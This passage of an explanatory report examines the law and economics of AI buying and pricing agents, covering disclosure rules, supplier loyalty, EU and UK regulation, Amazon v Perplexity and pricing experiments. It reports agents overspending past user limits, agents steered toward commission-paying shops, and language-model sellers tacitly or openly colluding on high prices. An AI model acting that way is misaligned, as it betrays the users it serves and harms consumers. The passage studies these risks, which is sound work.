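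The seller commits deceit if it lies about the price or about why it wants information. Its agent lies about the price if it falsely claims that nobody pays less than $195. It lies about why it wants information if it asks for the shopper's budget "to check whether you qualify for free delivery" and then uses the answer to raise the price. A vague remark such as "that's a great deal" is usually lawful sales talk.

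Some laws require disclosure instead. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, an online seller in the EU must tell consumers if it personalised the price "on the basis of automated decision-making". This seems to cover an offer that a seller's agent calculated from the most a particular shopper would be likely to pay. The seller need not reveal how it calculated the price or what others pay. The duty took effect after the UK had left the EU, and British law has no direct equivalent.

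New York requires a clear notice with the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The law counts information as personal data if a seller could reasonably link it to a particular consumer or device, so offers from an agent signed in to a customer's account would probably count. But a seller may not be using any individual's data if it charges every user of a certain buying agent more because that agent bargains badly.

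People can do little with such a notice except leave the shop. A buying agent could request the price again without signing in, or look for a cheaper shop. It can do this only if the seller includes the notice in the data it sends and the agent's supplier has designed the agent to act on it.

Article 13 of the Digital Fairness Act would go beyond disclosure only for some consumers. It would ban personalised prices based on profiling "in a manner that is reasonably likely to cause harm" if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. The article would not protect an ordinary adult who pays $195 because their agent revealed a $200 limit. It might not protect a vulnerable shopper either, since a seller's agent that deals only with other software may have no way of knowing who is buying.

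## What does the supplier of a buying agent owe its user?

The supplier of a buying agent owes its user what the contract promises and what general consumer law requires. It probably doesn't owe the loyalty that a human agent owes, so it can usually take money from the shops its agent chooses among, as long as it doesn't mislead users about this. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would make suppliers disclose such payments and ask the user before each purchase the payments affect. The shopper will usually have to rely on the contract to recover the extra $60 in case A or $50 in case B from the supplier.

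### When the supplier earns more if the user pays more

Suppose both shops in case B pay the agent supplier a 5% commission. The supplier earns $7.00 if its agent buys the headphones for $140 and $9.50 if it buys the same pair for $190, so it gains $2.50 from a choice that costs the shopper an extra $50. If only the more expensive shop pays commission, the supplier gains $9.50 from that choice. A supplier that adjusts its agent to increase revenue may end up with one that favours the shops that pay commission, even if nobody instructs the agent to do so.

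A supplier that sells its own goods has an even stronger reason to steer its users. Busch compares such steering with self-preferencing, in which a platform ranks its own products above those of competitors. The EU's Digital Markets Act bans the largest platforms from doing this. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, can also buy for the user. According to Pinsent Masons, Amazon reported that Rufus contributed nearly $12 billion in annualised sales in 2025 and that more than 300 million customers had used it. Many people already shop with software that belongs to the seller, though these figures don't show that Rufus steered anyone badly.

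A company could also supply both the buying agent and the seller's agent. It would then know the shopper's $200 limit and the seller's lowest acceptable price, and could favour whichever side paid it more.

Users can hardly detect any of this, because they don't see how the agent reached its choice. EU law already requires businesses that let consumers search several sellers' offers to disclose the main factors behind the ranking, and Busch thinks this duty probably extends to agents' recommendations. He is less sure that the extra transparency rules for online platforms apply, because an agent may not count as a platform. Even where these rules apply, a shopper who read that commission "may affect results" still wouldn't know that another shop had the same headphones for $140.

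### What a human agent owes

Suppose the shopper sends a friend to buy the headphones, and a shop secretly pays the friend $10 to buy them there. Under American agency law, as the Restatement summarises it, an agent (the friend) must act loyally for the benefit of the principal (the shopper) in everything connected with the task. The friend may not take money from the seller, work for the seller, or sell the shopper headphones the friend owns, unless the shopper agrees after learning the important facts.

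The shopper can claim the $10 even if the friend chose well and paid a fair price. English law is just as strict. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), a consultant helping investors buy a hotel in Monte Carlo took €10 million from the seller without properly telling the investors. The UK Supreme Court held that the money belonged to the investors.

Human agents must also follow instructions, take reasonable care and pass on information that matters to the principal. A friend who spent $260 despite the $200 limit would owe the shopper compensation, as would a friend who knew about the $140 offer and didn't mention it.

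But people who help with a purchase don't always owe the buyer loyalty. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), car dealers had arranged loans for their customers and taken commission from the lenders. The UK Supreme Court held that the dealers owed the customers no duty of loyalty, because each dealer was openly pursuing its own interest in selling a car. One customer, whose dealer's commission equalled 25% of the loan, still won under consumer credit law because the court found his relationship with the lender unfair.

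A British court would therefore probably ask whether the agent's supplier had undertaken to act for the user alone. A retailer's own shopping assistant resembles the car dealer, while a subscription agent advertised as a personal shopper that works only for you resembles the friend, although its terms of service may deny that it is anyone's agent.

### Should suppliers owe the same loyalty?

The main argument for a duty of loyalty is that users hand over the decision and cannot check how the agent made it. The employees in Anthropic's office trial mostly didn't notice when a weaker agent served them worse, so users are unlikely to notice a slightly biased one. Agents may also have access to a user's emails, calendar and past purchases. Busch warns that this knowledge could make them more manipulative, and suggests the law may have to require "loyalty by design".

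A loyalty rule would also make a claim easier to prove. To recover damages in case B, the shopper has to show what the agent would have done without the commission. Under a loyalty rule, the shopper would only have to show that the supplier took the commission secretly, and could claim the $9.50. That is a small sum for one shopper, but a supplier that risks losing all its secret commissions has little reason to take them.

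The main argument against the duty is that someone has to pay for the agent. Commission can fund a free service, and banning it might leave people who can't afford a subscription with a worse agent or none. Travel agents and insurance brokers have long lived on commission, and many of their customers are content with that.

It is also hard to say what a loyal agent should buy, because the cheapest headphones may arrive late and the best pair may cost $199. If users could sue whenever a better product turned up, suppliers might restrict their agents to a few well-known shops or make them ask the user about everything. Suppliers can also argue that they only provide a tool, and that a spreadsheet maker doesn't owe its users an accountant's duties. This comparison is weaker when the supplier's servers choose the product each time.

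These objections apply mainly to a general duty to find the best deal. They are much weaker against a ban on secret payments, because a supplier knows who pays it and can easily tell the user.

The proposed AI Agent Act in the United States would go further by imposing duties that users cannot waive, including following the user's instructions, avoiding self-dealing, keeping auditable records and taking the care of an ordinarily prudent person (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Suppliers could not use the data for advertising or unrelated commercial purposes. Davis Wright Tremaine expects these duties to push suppliers away from advertising and towards subscriptions, flat fees or sponsorship by businesses. A duty to follow instructions would cover case A directly.

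### Articles 26 and 27 of the Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposal of November 2026 approaches the problem through the agent's settings. Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can take actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts, without needing human intervention. An article by the law firm William Fry in Legal 500 notes that the recitals include AI systems under human oversight, so an agent is covered even if its user approves every purchase. The definition doesn't depend on the EU AI Act's, so it could also include simple programs that follow fixed rules, as the law firm Bristows points out in Dolejš's account. A program that reorders washing powder every month might qualify.

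Article 26 applies to any business that offers such a system to consumers, whether it is a shop with its own assistant or an independent supplier. The business must provide clear and accessible controls. The first time consumers use the agent, they must actively choose one of three levels of autonomy:

- They confirm every contract the agent proposes.
- They confirm only some contracts, according to criteria they set, such as a maximum price or a period for which the choice is valid.
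- They confirm nothing, and the agent concludes contracts alone.

Users can change this choice at any time. The supplier must also confirm the choice on a durable medium, which in EU law means a form the consumer can keep and consult later, such as an email. Before asking for approval, the agent must give the user the basic facts about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity.

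The table shows how these settings would apply to the headphones if the shopper asked to confirm only purchases above $200.

| Setting | The agent finds a pair for $190 | The agent finds a pair for $260 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything | It asks | It asks |
| Confirm only purchases above $200 | It buys | It asks |
| Confirm nothing | It buys | It buys, unless another instruction stops it |
| Any of these, but the shop pays the supplier for the proposal | It discloses the payment and asks | It discloses the payment and asks |

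Under Article 26, the agent must thus ask the shopper before exceeding a maximum price, whereas the cap in an AP2 mandate blocks the payment. If the agent buys the $260 pair without asking, the supplier has failed to give effect to the shopper's choice. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this breach would lead to the existing remedies for unfair practices, including compensation. The durable record would help the shopper prove the breach if it includes the $200 maximum as well as the chosen level of autonomy.

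The bottom row of the table comes from Article 26(4)(b), which William Fry calls the sharpest clause in the article. If the supplier receives any payment for proposing a contract or has any conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent must disclose this and obtain the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer has chosen full autonomy. The recitals give sponsored suggestions and a preference for a seller's products as examples. An agent funded by commissions would therefore have to ask before each purchase, while one funded by subscriptions could buy on its own.

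If most merchants pay commission on agent sales, as the PYMNTS survey suggests they expect to, users of such agents could be asked for approval before nearly every purchase. Many would start to approve without reading, so the message has to be useful enough to read. The shopper in case B would learn very little from "We may earn a commission", but could avoid the loss if told "this shop pays us $9.50, and another shop has the same pair for $140". The clause requires the supplier to disclose its interest, but it doesn't clearly require the agent to mention the better offer.

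It is also unclear how the clause applies to a shop's own assistant, which always has an interest in selling the shop's goods. If that interest counts as a conflict, no such assistant could buy without asking the user. If it doesn't, the clause would regulate an independent supplier with a small commission more strictly than a retailer that keeps the whole profit.

A chatbot that recommends headphones and leaves the purchase to the user seems to fall outside Article 26, because it doesn't conclude contracts. Yet people currently use AI far more to choose products than to buy them. General rules against hidden advertising would still apply to a chatbot that takes money for recommendations.

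Article 26 doesn't cover financial services either, although undisclosed commissions have caused some of the largest consumer disputes there, including the British one over car loans.

Article 27 eases the seller's duties to provide information when both sides of the sale are automated. This makes sense for notices that no human would see. But a user who has chosen not to confirm purchases may have nothing readable about a purchase until after the agent has paid, so a clear message at that point would be important for returns.

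According to Dolejš, Busch calls Articles 26 and 27 the most innovative part of the proposal and says the duty to disclose should keep AI agents from becoming "double agents". Busch isn't neutral, since the Commission's impact assessment draws on his work. Busch and colleagues add that neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act regulates buying agents, so the new articles would fill a gap.

The 2025 model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts from the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars that drafts model legislation, already required suppliers to disclose potential conflicts of interest (Article 12). The Commission's version adds the confirmation, which lets the user refuse a particular purchase. No legislature has to adopt the Institute's rules, but countries outside the EU could use them as a starting point.

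### The British approach

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of Article 26 and relies on existing law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its research, *Agentic AI and consumers*, on 9 March 2026, alongside guidance for businesses. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* describes the concern that companies could use dark patterns in agents to increase sales or engagement, with "worse personal outcomes" for consumers. It also mentions people delegating purchases in ways they can no longer easily scrutinise. These are warnings about what could happen, not measurements of how often suppliers steer their users today.

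The CMA's direct enforcement powers extend to the conduct of AI agents, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026). The CMA could therefore act against a supplier that promises to find the best price while its agent favours shops that pay a commission. A supplier that made no such promise would be harder to pursue, because the CMA would have to show that the supplier had left out information the average consumer needs, such as the commission.

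On 30 October 2026 the CMA and the regulators for financial services, data protection and communications published a joint statement, which DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) introduces. The statement explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the four regulators will work together, and with the government, as more people use them. It can guide suppliers but cannot create a duty of loyalty. British financial firms already owe something close to that duty, because the Financial Conduct Authority requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This rule could apply to a supplier whose agent arranges a loan, but not to one whose agent buys headphones.

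### Claiming under the contract

Busch finds that EU consumer law gives little specific guidance on how to divide the loss from an agent's mistake between the consumer, the supplier and the seller. American and British law have no special rule either, so the consumer has to start from the contract with the supplier.

In case A, the supplier has broken its promise if it advertised spending limits and its agent ignored one. If the headphones are worth $260, though, it can argue that the shopper got full value and so lost nothing. The shopper can reply that if the limit had worked, they would have bought a $200 pair and kept the other $60. Courts also expect people to limit their losses, so the claim is strongest when the sale is final. A shopper who could easily have returned the headphones may recover only the postage.

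In case B, the loss is easier to show, because another shop sold the same pair for $50 less. The supplier's breach is less clear, because the agent stayed within its limit and the seller told the lie. The supplier would be liable if it had promised to compare prices, or if any competent buying agent would have found the $140 offer.

American terms of service often make such claims difficult. Suppliers commonly provide the service "as is", disclaim any implied promise of quality, exclude indirect losses and cap their liability for other losses. OpenAI's general terms of December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. That cap would not reduce a $60 claim, but if an agent booked a non-refundable $900 hotel room in the wrong city, a user who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240.

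In cases A and B the disclaimers matter more than the cap, since they can defeat the claim. American courts are reluctant to let a general disclaimer cancel a specific promise, so the shopper has a stronger claim if it rests on the advertised spending limit. Many terms also require individual arbitration, which prevents users from joining a class action, and few people will go to arbitration alone over $60.

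### EU and UK rules on faulty digital services

Suppliers have less freedom in the EU. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 requires a digital service to match its description and to perform as consumers can reasonably expect. It covers services that people pay for and most of those they get in exchange for personal data, so it applies to many agents that charge no fee. An agent that pays $260 despite a $200 limit is very probably faulty. A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't excuse the supplier. The supplier can provide an agent that falls short of what consumers normally expect only if it told the user about the particular shortcoming beforehand and the user expressly and separately accepted it.

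If a fault shows up while the supplier is providing a continuous service, the directive also requires the supplier to prove that the service was in order. This helps a shopper who has no access to the agent's logs.

But the directive's own remedies are modest. The user can have the service repaired, pay less for it or end the contract. If the agent costs $20 a month and is useless for one month, the price reduction is $20, which is less than the $60 overspend. The directive leaves compensation for other losses to national law. German law, for example, allows damages unless the supplier shows that it was not at fault. A clause that excluded or tightly capped such damages would have to pass the EU's test for unfair terms, and inappropriate limits on liability are on the EU's list of terms that may be unfair.

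Case B is harder under these rules because it depends on how well consumers can expect an agent to resist a lie. A supplier could point out that people also believe false warranties. The shopper would do better to argue that a buying agent should compare prices, since that is a large part of why people want one.

In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires suppliers to perform services with reasonable care and skill. They cannot exclude this duty or limit their liability to less than the price of the service, and a higher cap must still be fair. The Act has separate rules for digital content, which must be of satisfactory quality however careful the supplier was. It doesn't clearly classify a buying agent as a service or as digital content. The user would often prefer the digital content rules, but these generally apply only if the user paid money for the content, so they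 may not protect someone using a free agent.

### Negligence and purely financial loss

The law of negligence asks whether the supplier took reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea in 1947 as a formula, under which a person is careless if they omit a precaution whose cost *B* is lower than the probability *P* of the harm multiplied by its size *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose checking a second shop costs the supplier 10 cents of computing and has a 5% chance of saving the user $50. The expected saving is $2.50, 25 times the cost, so a careful supplier would make the check. The experiments by Li and colleagues could support this argument, because checking before payment greatly improved some agents' choices, although it also slowed their purchases.

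Case A is simpler. Ordinary software can check $260 against a $200 limit easily and with complete reliability. A supplier that leaves the limit to the language model's judgement will struggle to justify that choice, particularly since tests by Zhu and colleagues showed that models sometimes overspend.

However, proving carelessness is often not enough. In both cases the shopper has lost only money, and courts in the United States and England generally reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss without injury or damage to property. They fear a flood of claims and expect people to deal with such risks in their contracts.

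English law makes an exception for a defendant who assumed responsibility towards the claimant. The leading case, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), concerned a bank's careless reference about a customer's finances. The bank escaped liability only because it had disclaimed responsibility. A supplier that invites people to trust its agent with their money might fall within this exception. It would rely on its disclaimer, which a consumer could challenge as unfair. American courts allow similar claims mainly against professionals such as accountants, and supplying buying agents is not a recognised profession.

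The rule also protects the model developer when another company supplies the agent. The shopper has no contract with the developer and has lost only money, so a claim against the developer would usually fail. The supplier may be able to recover from the developer under the contract between them.

### Why the new Product Liability Directive doesn't cover an overspend

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were careful. No contract term can exclude this liability. The directive would therefore remove most of the shopper's difficulties if it covered the loss.

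The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. According to its recitals, pure economic loss does not by itself create liability. An agent that spends $260 instead of $200, or overpays by $50, has damaged nothing the shopper owns. The directive could apply if an agent deleted the shopper's family photographs while looking for a receipt, or made the shopper ill by ordering food containing an allergen they had told it to avoid.

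The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Britain's product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, excludes purely financial loss too, and it is uncertain whether software alone counts as a product under it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity and the seller's power to exclude agents

A loyal agent can help its user only in shops it can enter. Suppose the shop with the $140 headphones in case B blocks outside agents. The buying agent then can't see the cheaper offer and may pay $190, however loyal it is. The lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity is about this power to block agents.

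Perplexity's Comet browser has a built-in assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it would not authorise such products. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant's traffic. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

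On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. The anti-hacking statute punishes unauthorised access, so the judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, according to the part of the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). It cannot work without the user's direction. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon using a tool, and that Perplexity probably does not access it. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes this as the first federal appeals decision on how the statute applies to AI agents.

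The judges also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

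The ruling doesn't give agents a right to access shops. Retail Insight Network notes that the court limited its ruling to the facts of the case and set no broader principles on agents or on liability under other laws. Amazon can still use technical barriers, and it may have other claims, for example if a customer breaks its terms of use. A court might also rule differently on an agent that shops entirely from its supplier's computers while the user sleeps, because the supplier would look more like the one accessing the shop.

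The court's reasoning could be used against consumers. If Comet is only the user's tool, Perplexity can argue that the user also made any bad purchase, and that Perplexity owes the user no more than a toolmaker would. The anti-hacking ruling doesn't settle that point, and a company that sells a tool can still be liable when the tool doesn't do what the company promised.

Sellers have some good reasons to keep agents out. Attackers can hijack agents through prompt injection, and a shop may have to refund orders that nobody wanted. But Amazon also promotes its own shopping assistant, and it could lose sales if an outside agent compares prices. A large shop can also set conditions for entry. For example, it could admit only agents whose suppliers agree not to show competitors' prices at the checkout, which would give an independent supplier a conflict of interest.

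Legislators could require large shops to work with independent buying agents, as a bill from US Senator Mark Warner would require of large platforms. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* compares this approach with the EU's Digital Markets Act. Such a requirement would also need rules on conflicts of interest. Otherwise, a shopper who distrusts Amazon's own agent might replace it with an independent one that takes commission from other shops.

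## Can pricing agents keep prices high without an agreement?

Sellers' pricing agents can keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, at least in simulated markets. This could explain case C, where every shop asks $195 for headphones that would cost $160 if the sellers competed. Simple learning algorithms keep prices high by retaliating against price cuts. Language models often charge high prices too, but many don't retaliate, so a rival could win their customers by charging less. Buying agents could make high prices harder or easier to sustain.

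### Why a seller may not undercut

Suppose two shops sell the headphones. Each shop pays $120 a pair and sets its price once a week. Some shoppers prefer one shop's delivery or returns policy, so the more expensive shop still sells a few pairs. The figures in this table are invented but consistent with each other.

| Prices this week | Pairs sold | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $160 | 160 each | $6,400 each |
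| Both charge $195 | 125 each | $9,375 each |
| One charges $160, the other $195 | 265 and 20 | $10,600 and $1,500 |
| Both charge $220 | 100 each | $10,000 each |

The competitive price is $160, because when both shops charge that, neither can earn more this week by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both shops would charge $220.

If the shops competed for only one week, a shop charging $195 could earn an extra $1,225 by cutting its price to $160. But they compete again the next week. If the rival responds by charging $160 too, each shop earns $6,400 a week instead of $9,375. The shop that cut first then loses $2,975 for every week the retaliation lasts, so one week is enough to wipe out its gain. A shop that expects this keeps its price at $195, and so does its rival, although they have never been in contact.

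Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give a condition for this to work when each seller can choose only the high or the competitive price and retaliation lasts forever. Let *D* be the profit from undercutting, *C* the profit when both charge the high price, and *N* the competitive profit. Let *δ* be the value a seller puts on a dollar of next week's profit, compared with a dollar today. Neither seller undercuts if, for both of them,

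*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*)

For the headphones, this is 1,225 / 4,200, or 0.29. Nearly every firm values next week's profit more highly than that, so impatience is unlikely to lead a seller to undercut the high price. It's harder for the sellers to settle on the same high price, and to expect retaliation, without discussing either.

Researchers usually measure the result with a profit-gain index:

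Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. In case C it is (9,375 − 6,400) / (10,000 − 6,400), or 0.83. The shops earn 83% of the extra profit a monopolist could earn, and each shopper pays $35 more than under competition.

A high index doesn't prove that anyone would retaliate against a price cut. A shop may charge $195 only because its software failed to find a lower price that would earn more. Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that retaliation sustains. The shopper pays the same either way. Better software would correct a mistake, but even with very good software, $195 can be the sensible price if a cut is expected to bring retaliation.

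### Learning algorithms that punish price cuts

The pricing experiments described here mostly use the same artificial market, in which a unit costs the seller $1. With two sellers, the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had Q-learning programs set the prices in this market. A Q-learning program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each price in each situation. It updates the table after every sale period and tries random prices less often over time. Each program could choose from 15 prices and kept a record of only the previous period's prices. The programs were given no information about customers' demand, no instruction to collude and no way to communicate.

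With two sellers, the index settled between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on how the programs learned, and was 0.85 in the setting the researchers studied most closely. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers let the programs finish learning, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, typically to about $1.54 when the shared price had been $1.78. The two then gradually raised their prices again, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

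The researchers also tested programs for which retaliation could not work well. When the programs gave little weight to future profits, the index fell to 0.16. It was also low when they had no memory of past prices, and rounding to the 15 available prices could account for up to 0.12 of it. High prices therefore appeared mainly when programs could detect a price cut and gave enough weight to the future profits they would lose to retaliation. A general failure to learn would not explain that pattern.

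One objection is that these programs learn far too slowly for real shops. In a typical setting, they needed 850,000 periods to finish learning, or about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices began to rise long before learning ended, and that firms can train software before using it. But when the researchers paired trained programs with new opponents, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

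Other critics argue that high prices can come from too little experimentation, as Lee (2026) explains in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Tran and Yu (2026) found evidence for both sides in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. Q-learning programs in the pricing market responded to a forced price cut with an even larger one, which confirms the earlier result. But when similar programs traded a financial asset, they held back their trading almost as much as a cartel would and made nearly half of a cartel's extra profit without retaliating. They held back because a learning bias made them give up aggressive trades too soon.

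### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, the researchers used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to estimate the software's effect.

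In a working-paper version, Assad and co-authors report that adopting pricing software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise is a little over 2 cents.

If the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. Margins rose only when both competing stations adopted it, which also suggests that the programs were responding to each other. But the researchers could not force one station to cut its price and watch the other respond, as Calvano and colleagues did with their programs, so they could only infer retaliation. High prices are also easier to sustain for petrol, because German stations' prices become public almost immediately and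 the product is nearly identical everywhere.

### Language models as sellers

Slow learning is not a problem with language models, because a firm can give one a short instruction and let it set prices the same day. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same artificial market for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation.

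The researchers tested two versions of the instructions 21 times each. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A firm could therefore raise prices by choosing a phrase that looks harmless. Asking the model doesn't help much, since ChatGPT replied that it would not lead a merchant to collude when the researchers asked.

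Telling the agents to prefer early profits to later ones also had almost no effect on prices. The average price was $1.69 with or without this instruction, even though impatience should make undercutting more attractive. Agents given the instruction wrote about price wars more often than those without it.

Fish and colleagues then tested whether agents were keeping prices high to avoid a price war. They returned to early periods of the finished runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 4 cents on average, roughly 5% of the monopoly markup. This shows that such notes affect prices, although they also erased the agent's other notes, which may have contributed to the increase.

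In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, which gives an index of 0.43. This much more capable model still charged more than the competitive price, though its profits were well below the monopoly level.

### Do language models retaliate?

Fish and colleagues found that when one agent lowered its price, the other tended to lower its own in the next period. They read this as a sign of retaliation, but a seller that cares only about today's profit also lowers its price somewhat when a rival does. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model they had told to consider only the current period.

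They therefore used a stricter test. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared its rival's prices in the copy and the original. Of nine language models that set prices on instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 retaliated. It matched the cut in full, while a seller maximising current profit would have matched about 37% of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. These sessions were shorter than those of Fish and colleagues, and in two of them prices were still falling at the end.

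Many of the other models seemed to choose prices by crude rules. Multiplying every price and cost by ten should not affect a rational seller's choices, but it changed the index in six of seven tests. Several models wrote about price wars but never started one.

Tran and Yu also trained one version of a small model against a rival that always copied its last price, and another against a rival that often undercut it. When each version faced a copy of itself, both charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. They differed only when one copy was forced to cut its price. In the first version, the other copy ignored the cut, so undercutting was profitable, while in the second, the other copy matched it, so undercutting lost money. The second result was fragile, because it appeared in only four of nine training runs and small cuts were still profitable. But it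 shows that price records alone may not be enough to tell whether sellers' agents would retaliate against a price cut.

GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025. Sellers can now use much stronger models, which may be better at retaliating or at noticing when a rival would not retaliate.

### Different models and more sellers

Competing shops may well buy their software from different companies. Lee placed four sellers in the market and used four cheap models with their reasoning turned off or set to a minimum: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Either all four sellers used the same model, two used one model and two used another, or each used a different one. Lee repeated each combination 20 times, with 200 periods per run. With four sellers, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05.

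| Sellers | Average price | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 0.02 |

The GPT sellers have a negative index because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost customers, not because they competed. The high prices hurt both the sellers and the shoppers.

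Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average index was 0.31 for mixed markets and 0.40 for uniform ones, a difference that chance could explain. The market with one seller of each kind was close to competitive, but that result was not statistically significant either after a correction for the number of comparisons.

The high prices in the Gemini and Claude markets came largely from the models' opening prices. Gemini opened at $3.00 and Claude at $2.50 in every run. They lowered their prices for about 30 periods and then mostly stopped. After that, they responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only about one time in five. Lee calculates that a seller cutting to $1.50 while the others charged the monopoly price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period. A more aggressive competitor might therefore bring these prices down quickly. In mixed markets, the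 models that priced slightly below Gemini already earned more than Gemini did.

Keppo and colleagues varied other features, using a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and ten runs of each arrangement.

| Sellers' agents | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two that value future profits | $1.80 | 22% |
| One that values future profits, one that ignores them | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two, of which only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
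| One larger model, one smaller | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five | $1.51 | 3% |

They conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ or when there are many of them. Their figures probably overstate how much extra sellers weaken collusion, because every percentage is measured against $1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. Lee gives a competitive price of $1.33 for four sellers in the same market. A price of $1.63 is about 23% above that, and by this measure four sellers' agents look no more competitive than two.

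### When sellers' agents can talk

All these pricing agents could communicate only through their prices. Direct messages make coordination much easier. In a simulation described in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents that could message each other proposed and agreed on a fixed price of 15 from the first turn. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) had language models trade metal in lots worth $80 each to sellers and $100 each to buyers. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other, and groups that mixed different models did not always collude less.

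Agents that can talk to each other don't necessarily enforce cooperation. When Tran and Yu let traders exchange one message per period, one model proposed acting together in about 80% of its messages, but it never made threats or punished a trader for deviating. Messages also change the legal position because they may amount to an agreement.

The evidence is mixed on whether a firm can prevent collusion by forbidding it. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a written prohibition did not reduce collusion but external enforcement did.

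### When buyers have agents too

Critics are right that these markets are artificial. Their products and sellers are usually fixed, but a new competitor can make high prices harder to sustain. When Calvano and colleagues let one seller enter and leave at random, the index fell below 0.60. The pricing experiments also use a formula in place of customers, so they can't directly show what happens when buying agents replace human shoppers.

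Buying agents could push prices down by searching more shops than people do. People often visit only one or two shops, so a shop that cuts its price may win few new customers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI agents can intensify competition by making search easier. If every buying agent found the cheapest pair, the first shop to charge less than $195 could win nearly the whole market.

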